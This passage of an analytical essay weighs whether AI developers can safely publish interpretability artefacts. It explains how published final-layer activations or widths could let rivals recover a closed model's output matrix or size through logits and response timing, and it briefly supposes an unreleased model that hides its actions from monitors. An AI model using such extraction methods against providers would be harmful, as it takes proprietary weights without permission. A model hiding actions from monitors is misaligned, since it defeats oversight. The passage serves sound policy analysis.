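The vectors in the file have to be the ones that enter the last layer, after normalisation. If the developer recorded them just before that step, the rival could usually normalise them itself, but the step's learned scaling factors would be mixed into the recovered weights. Rounding would also introduce errors, which the rival could reduce by using more than $d$ prompts and finding the best overall fit.

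The rival still needs the logits, and many providers have made these much harder to get. Published activations would ease that problem too. Write $w_i$ for the row of $W$ that belongs to token $i$, $h_j$ for the final vector of prompt $j$, and $c_j$ for that prompt's unknown constant. A visible log-probability is then

$$\ell_{ij} = w_i \cdot h_j - c_j.$$

With $h_j$ public, this is a linear equation for the unknown weights, and every visible log-probability supplies another. NightVision needs a set of tokens whose scores are visible for every prompt it uses, but here a rival could combine scattered observations. This would still be a lot of work because each row has 4,096 unknowns. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require at least 410 million log-probabilities, and rare tokens seldom appear.

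The exact $W$ would let a rival convert the logits for any new prompt into the developer's own final vector, though it would give no better copy of the last layer's outputs than $WG$ does. Probes or features that the developer had published for the final layer would then work on every prompt the rival could get logits for. Releasing $W$ once, in a modest file, could therefore give the rival continuing access to the final layer for as long as the provider kept the same weights and returned enough scores.

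### Middle-layer activations don't allow the same step

Templeton and colleagues worked at the middle layer. Activations from there would not reveal $W$ in this way, because half of the model's layers lie between that layer and the logits, and those layers are nonlinear.

Suppose the four-token model first computes a middle vector $m$ and then obtains $h$ by replacing negative entries with zero. The middle vector $(1,-1)$ gives $h = (1,0)$ and the logits $(1,0,1,2)$, while $(-1,1)$ gives $h = (0,1)$ and the logits $(0,1,1,-1)$. The two middle vectors add up to $(0,0)$, whose logits are all zero, but the two lists of logits add up to $(1,1,2,1)$. If a matrix turned middle vectors into logits, these two results would be equal, so there is no such matrix to invert.

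A rival could still look for the matrix that fits best. Ayonrinde and Lindsey build their lenses in a related way, by averaging Jacobians, which are matrices that measure how small changes in a layer's activations affect later ones. Their lens worked better when they grouped similar activations and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor readings. With published middle-layer activations and the matching logits, a rival could probably fit a crude lens for a closed model. It would describe the average combined effect of all the later layers, and the rival couldn't separate out the last layer's effect.

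The middle and final layers may also have more in common than this small example suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If the same is true of closed models, directions from a middle layer could give clues about the last layer's coordinates. A middle-layer file may therefore reveal something about $W$, but such clues are much weaker than a matrix that a rival can invert.

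### A published width improves timing estimates

The second combination involves response times, from which NightVision can learn only the product of a model's depth and width. It divides this product by its estimate of the width to get the depth. The reasoning that follows again relies on published formulas, here from Ellis and colleagues, who did not measure the result.

NightVision's estimates of the width were wrong by 23% on average. Suppose an estimate is 23% too high. The estimated depth is then

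$$\hat{L} = \frac{L}{1.23} \approx 0.81\, L,$$

which is about 19% too low. Nearly all of a model's parameters are in its layers, and their number grows with $L d^2$. With the two wrong values, this becomes

$$\hat{L}\,\hat{d}^2 = \frac{L}{1.23} \times (1.23\, d)^2 = 1.23\, L d^2.$$

The token table and output matrix grow in proportion to the width, so the formula overestimates them by 23% as well. The estimated total size is therefore about 23% too high. For the model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 8.03 billion parameters from the earlier calculation, a rival would estimate 26 layers and 9.9 billion parameters.

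Underestimating the width has the opposite effect, as in the earlier example, and may be more common for large dense models.

A published width would remove this error. Timing would still be imprecise, since the average error for larger models was about 53% even with the true width. The estimates for Qwen2.5-7B were closer, within about 16% for depth and 14% for total size. Those for two of IBM's Granite models were much worse, because the models couldn't accept prompts long enough for the timing formula to apply.

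Already knowing the width would cut a rival's costs much more than it would improve accuracy, because the rival would need only the cheap timing queries. The rival could also try the method on models that return only text, such as Gemini 3 Pro, though GPT-6 Astra would remain difficult because it always reasons before it answers.

Publishing a closed model's depth can help an attacker estimate its width. Suppose a paper reports that a model has 32 layers, and timing suggests that depth times width is about 131,000. Dividing gives a width of about 4,100. If the timing estimate could be up to 30% above or below the true value, the width could be anywhere from about 3,150 to 5,850. This estimate is much less precise than the 2024 attack's, but it costs almost nothing. A developer that wants to keep its model's width secret therefore has a reason to avoid numbering the layers in its diagrams.

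## Whether the baseline justifies sharing with rivals

Suppose a developer has built a probe that detects when its closed model is about to write insecure code, and wants to publish it so that other companies can build similar monitors. A colleague objects that the file would reveal the model's width. One possible answer is that competitors could find out the width anyway. Written out in full, this answer is an argument with four premises:

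1. A rival can learn the fact by querying the model.
2. The rival can do so at an acceptable cost and risk.
3. Publishing the fact therefore adds little to what the rival could know.
4. The benefit to safety outweighs this small addition.

If all four premises are true, the developer should publish the probe. But the argument covers only part of the file, because the probe is also a direction inside the model. If that direction comes from an inner layer, no known attack on a production model could recover it, so the first premise is false for that part of the disclosure.

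### Models that rivals can't query

The first premise also fails for any model that the developer hasn't released. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic also limited the use of one frontier model inside the company while it continued testing. During such a pause, competitors can't measure the model through an API, so a published width would be new to them.

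Model-stealing attacks provide even less of a baseline for a planned model, because nobody can query a model that doesn't exist yet. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Even before pretraining begins, a research plan or a set of test results could reveal a model's intended design.

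Disclosing something before a model's release matters in this industry, even if rivals could learn it by querying the model afterwards. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, learning something useful three months early could also be substantial. The developer can avoid the problem by publishing after the release, and for most research the wait would do little harm. It could do a lot of harm if the researchers had found that the unreleased model hides its actions from monitors, since other companies might be training models with the same fault. Urgency, rather than what rivals could learn by query, would then be a good reason to publish early.

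A better reply is that a new model may share its design with an older one. If the developer made the new model by training a released one further, both have the same width, and rivals can measure it on the released model. But only the developer knows for certain whether the two models are related in this way, so rivals would learn something from a paper that confirmed it.

Some rivals can't query even a released model without breaking rules. A provider can refuse customers in certain countries, or forbid competitors in its terms of service from training on the model's answers. Rivals can get around these barriers with fraudulent accounts or bought conversations. So a rival willing to break the rules has nearly the same baseline as an ordinary customer, while one that obeys them may have no access. A developer that assumes the rule-breaker's baseline for everyone will underestimate how much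 a publication gives to competitors that follow the rules.

### What publication saves a rival

Extraction costs money, gives an approximate answer and may attract the provider's attention, whereas a rival can read a publication for free, without being noticed, and get an exact answer that the developer has confirmed. The second premise is that these differences are small enough to ignore.

A simple calculation shows when that is true. Let $V$ be what the exact fact is worth to a rival, $q$ the chance that extraction gives a usable answer, and $C$ the cost of extraction. Let $r$ be the chance that the provider notices, and $L$ what the rival would lose if it did, for instance through banned accounts or a lawsuit. If an unusable answer is worth nothing, extraction is worth $qV - C - rL$ on average, and a sensible rival attempts it only if this is positive. Publication gives the rival the full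 $V$, so the rival gains

$$G = V - \max(0,\; qV - C - rL).$$

The extraction costs below follow the earlier estimates, and the other numbers are invented:

| Fact | $V$ | $q$ | $C$ | $rL$ | Gain from publication, $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width, API of early 2024 | $100,000 | 100% | $800 | $0 | $800 |
| Width, restricted API | $100,000 | 50% | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Width, restricted API, for a rival that values it more | $2,000,000 | 50% | $400,000 | $100,000 | $1,500,000 |
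| Rough total size | $10,000 | 90% | $5 | $0 | $1,005 |

The second premise holds in the first row, where publication saves the rival only $800. In the second row, it is technically true that rivals could get the width anyway, but this is irrelevant because extraction isn't worth attempting, and the rival would never have known the width without the publication.

In the third row, the rival would have attempted the extraction, and $1 million of its $1.5 million gain comes from being certain of the answer. For example, queries left real doubt about gpt-3.5-turbo's width that OpenAI could have settled in a sentence.

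The chance of detection depends on the method. Questions about obscure facts look much like ordinary use, while the billions of calls needed to measure a model's width do not. The reported fall in the extraction of Claude's reasoning suggests that providers are also getting better at detection.

The formula also provides the best defence of sharing, because $G$ can never be larger than $V$. A fact can be expensive to extract and still be useless. If knowing the width were worth only $1,000 to a competitor, publishing it would give away at most $1,000, however much extraction cost. Finlayson's team doubted that knowing the width would help a competitor improve its own model. A developer that wants to publish a width would do better to argue that it is worth little to rivals than to argue that they could measure it themselves.

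### Closing the leak instead

The third premise compares a publication, which is permanent, with an API, which the provider can change. To a developer applying the argument in February 2024, publishing the widths of all its models would have seemed harmless, because anyone could then measure a model's width for a few hundred dollars. Within months, OpenAI and Google had changed their APIs in ways that made measuring a width much harder. Those changes would not have protected a width that was already in a paper.

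*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) explains that a developer can't withdraw a publication, because people may have downloaded it and web archives keep copies. Even if every copy disappeared, someone might remember the method and rebuild it. The paper therefore advises researchers to be cautious by default.

Facts about a particular model lose value as it ages, though. The width of gpt-3.5-turbo is of little use now that OpenAI has scheduled the model's shutdown. A permanent disclosure is therefore less serious than it sounds, provided the developer has stopped using the same design. A publication about a method may stay useful much longer.

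Finding a leak can also be a reason to fix it. OpenAI changed its API after hearing from Carlini's team, when it could have concluded instead that the last layer was no longer worth protecting.

But a provider may have good reasons to leave a leak open, since closing it can hurt ordinary customers. If the provider knows what its API reveals and has decided to accept it, the baseline is fairly stable and the third premise becomes more plausible. A developer can ask whether it would close the leak if doing so had no downsides. If it would, it still regards the leaked information as secret and shouldn't use the leak to justify publishing it.

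Small disclosures also accumulate, and some reveal more together than separately. Doubling the number of publications about a model from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

Most of those pairs will be harmless, and a developer could check the important ones by keeping a list of everything it has revealed about each model. However, Hobbhahn and Chan argue that a few findings have most of the impact, both good and bad. Publishing five minor results without harm is therefore weak evidence that a major one is safe to publish.

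### Who benefits from the disclosure

The fourth premise requires a safety benefit to weigh against the leak. Explaining Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy, Amodei says other companies can adopt technical safety innovations once someone has published them. Hobbhahn and Chan add that publication lets researchers build on each other's work and find mistakes in it, and attracts new people to the field. They also think people explain their work better and check it more carefully when they know they will publish it.

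The benefits of sharing should also be measured against what people can already learn by querying the model. If competitors can easily learn a fact that way, so can safety researchers, and publishing it does little for either group. The argument for sharing is therefore strongest when sharing helps least. It would justify publishing the approximate size of a model, which hardly anyone needs for safety work. It is much weaker for the insecure-code probe. Other teams couldn't have built the probe without access to the model, so publishing it both helps safety researchers and leaks something to competitors.

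A large AI company can afford a $400,000 extraction, but most university researchers can't. Publishing the result would save the company some money and give those researchers something they couldn't have bought. This difference is an argument for publication when the result matters for safety. However, publication would also help small competitors, which may be as short of money as the academics.

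The developer should also check which part of the disclosure produces the benefit. Other companies can't run the insecure-code probe on their own models, because its numbers only fit the model it came from. They could use a description of the training data and method, along with the probe's error rate, none of which reveals the model's width. Anthropic separated the parts of its disclosure in this way with its natural language autoencoders.

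If the developer leaves out the numbers, outsiders can't check the result. If it reports that its probe catches 95% of insecure code, for example, competitors have to trust that figure. Independent evaluators could do some of the checking. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators such as METR and SecureBio "employee-like access" to its models. An evaluator with that access could test the probe and publish the error rate without publishing the probe.

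Sending the file privately to a few competitors creates a legal problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that exchanging competitively sensitive information can make collusion easier even without a formal agreement. Access to another company's unreleased model is a particular concern because a competitor could use it to infer market-sensitive information. The paper recommends exploring new legislation or regulation to reduce the legal uncertainty around safety collaboration.

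### Facts about a model and methods for studying it

Even if all four premises were true, they would justify sharing only facts about a model. Querying Claude can't reveal how to train a sparse autoencoder, or how to use one to find a fault in the training data. Most interpretability papers contain such methods, so comparing them with API access leaves out much of what a rival could learn from them.

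Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which interpretability research can make AI more capable:

- A researcher who is trying to make a network easier to understand may find a change that also makes it work better. They knew of no case in which this had happened.
- A finding may give someone else the idea for a new design.
- Interpretability tools may speed up ordinary development by showing engineers what a model has learned.

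Their two examples of new ideas were both inspired by Anthropic's work on induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, the head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry".

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines H3 and Hyena, two alternatives to attention. The Hyena paper says it "would not have been possible" without several sources of inspiration, including research on the mechanisms of transformers. The case study says these architectures probably won't bring advanced AI much closer, but cites them as evidence that understanding a system can help people make it more powerful. Querying a closed model, however many times, would not have replaced the published explanation of induction heads.

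Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the study of attention mechanisms with numerous fundamental improvements to models. That work includes research on attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention without contributing much meaning. Potts counts informal analysis and experimentation as interpretability, so someone with a narrower definition would give the field less credit. In an example of the third route, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages. Fixing that fault improves the product, whether or not the fix counts as safety work.

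Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that the question in their title has no general answer. They recommend that researchers first show work with high potential to increase capabilities to a small number of trusted people, and publish low-risk work widely. They consider fundamental insights the riskiest, since these can lead to new architectures or training methods. Probes seem less risky to them, and finding one more circuit carries very little risk.

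A comparison with API queries would almost reverse this ranking. A probe contains numbers from inside a model and reveals the model's width, whereas a general insight about transformers reveals nothing about any particular model. A developer that cared only about protecting model secrets would therefore restrict the probe and publish the insight.

The people whom Hobbhahn and Chan asked for comment disagreed with each other:

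- Richard, who gave only a first name, thought researchers should publish almost all interpretability work and had much bigger things to worry about.
- Stephen Casper pointed out that making a network more interpretable usually makes it less capable, and suggested that work too risky to publish may not be worth doing.
- Neel Nanda also cared more about the choice of research than about publication rules, and opposed secrecy because the field still had so much to learn.
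- Lucius thought interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it was still so bad. Solving alignment would take a far deeper understanding of networks, which would probably also lead to large gains in capability.

Lucius's explanation fits the later evidence better than the idea that interpretability is inherently harmless. Interpretability tools have improved since 2023, and companies now use some of them to debug their models. But this doesn't show that secrecy is the right response, because the same improvements have made them more useful for safety.

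In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) supported interpretability research but wanted researchers to stop publishing if their understanding could significantly advance AI capabilities. They would instead share it freely within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use it to advance capabilities. A competing AI company would have trouble making that promise because its business is to advance them.

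A commenter on Soares's post objected that secrecy would be especially harmful for tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. The commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for good interpretability software that everyone could use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard interpretability as dual-use. They want researchers to weigh possible harms before publishing, but they don't think these harms justify restricting the research.

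Rivals can apply a published method to their own models or to open-weight ones, without any access to the developer's. This is the main reason a comparison with queries can't measure the effect of sharing methods. To use invented numbers, suppose a published method lets a rival train its models with 5% less computing power, and the rival would otherwise have needed six months to discover it. If the rival spends $1 billion on training in those six months, the publication is worth about $50 million to it, regardless of the price of querying the developer's model.

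The same fact also supports a different argument for sharing. A rival with capable researchers and an open-weight model may discover the method through its own interpretability research. The relevant baseline is then how long that would take. It may not take long for methods that work on any transformer, but it could take longer for methods that depend on abilities only the newest models have. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. A rival with its own frontier model wouldn't need to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

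### Sharing with rival countries

The competitor may also be in a rival country, which adds risks that a price per query can't capture. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of working together on AI safety:

- The research could advance AI capabilities worldwide, including harmful ones.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leading country.
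- It could expose secrets about other strategic technologies. For example, researchers who estimate the damage that AI cyberattacks could do may need to know the weak points of a country's infrastructure.
- It could give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

An API baseline helps mainly with the second risk, and only when the rival would learn a fact about a model. It can't show whether a method would improve everyone's models or whether a jointly built interpretability tool contains a backdoor.

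Bucknall and colleagues consider these risks in four areas of research. They judge cooperation on verification mechanisms and shared protocols to be easier than cooperation on infrastructure or evaluations, though they don't advise against the latter two. Interpretability isn't one of the four areas and comes up only indirectly, when they cite NNsight and NDIF, which give researchers access to the internals of open-weight models, as an example of software infrastructure.

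Their reasoning still suggests where interpretability would fit. They consider verification relatively safe because it mostly confirms claims a developer has already made, whereas an evaluation uncovers new information. Interpretability research usually does too, so it probably belongs with the harder cases. They also give an example of how a research technique can become a capability. Telling a language model to "think step by step" helped show the best it could do in a test, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models.

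Two of their historical examples suggest how rivals could limit what they reveal. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. An AI developer could likewise explain how its monitor works and leave out the numbers from its own model. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An interpretability tool could be limited in a similar way, for instance by showing an inspector whether a monitor had raised an alarm but not the activations behind it. Each yes-or-no answer would still leak a little, so the parties would also have to agree on the number of questions.

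In the Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, Bengio and colleagues make the broader proposal that companies and countries cooperate on "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers can share with little risk to themselves. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange information about aviation safety. Their examples include certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. People from Anthropic and Alibaba contributed to the report. Two months after its publication, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a distillation campaign that had begun in the same month as the conference behind the report. An interest in shared safety research therefore doesn't stop companies from suspecting each other.

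Amodei's proposals combine cooperation and suspicion more explicitly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The November essay says the United States should pursue such coordination with China but keep its export controls. Neither position settles whether an American company should send a Chinese one its interpretability research.

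Bengio and colleagues expect safety research to be a mutual interest "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". A file of activations from a closed model could easily fall under that exception. The developer could cite the price of extraction to argue that the model's width is no longer sensitive, but it would need a separate argument for the activations and for any new method in the accompanying paper.
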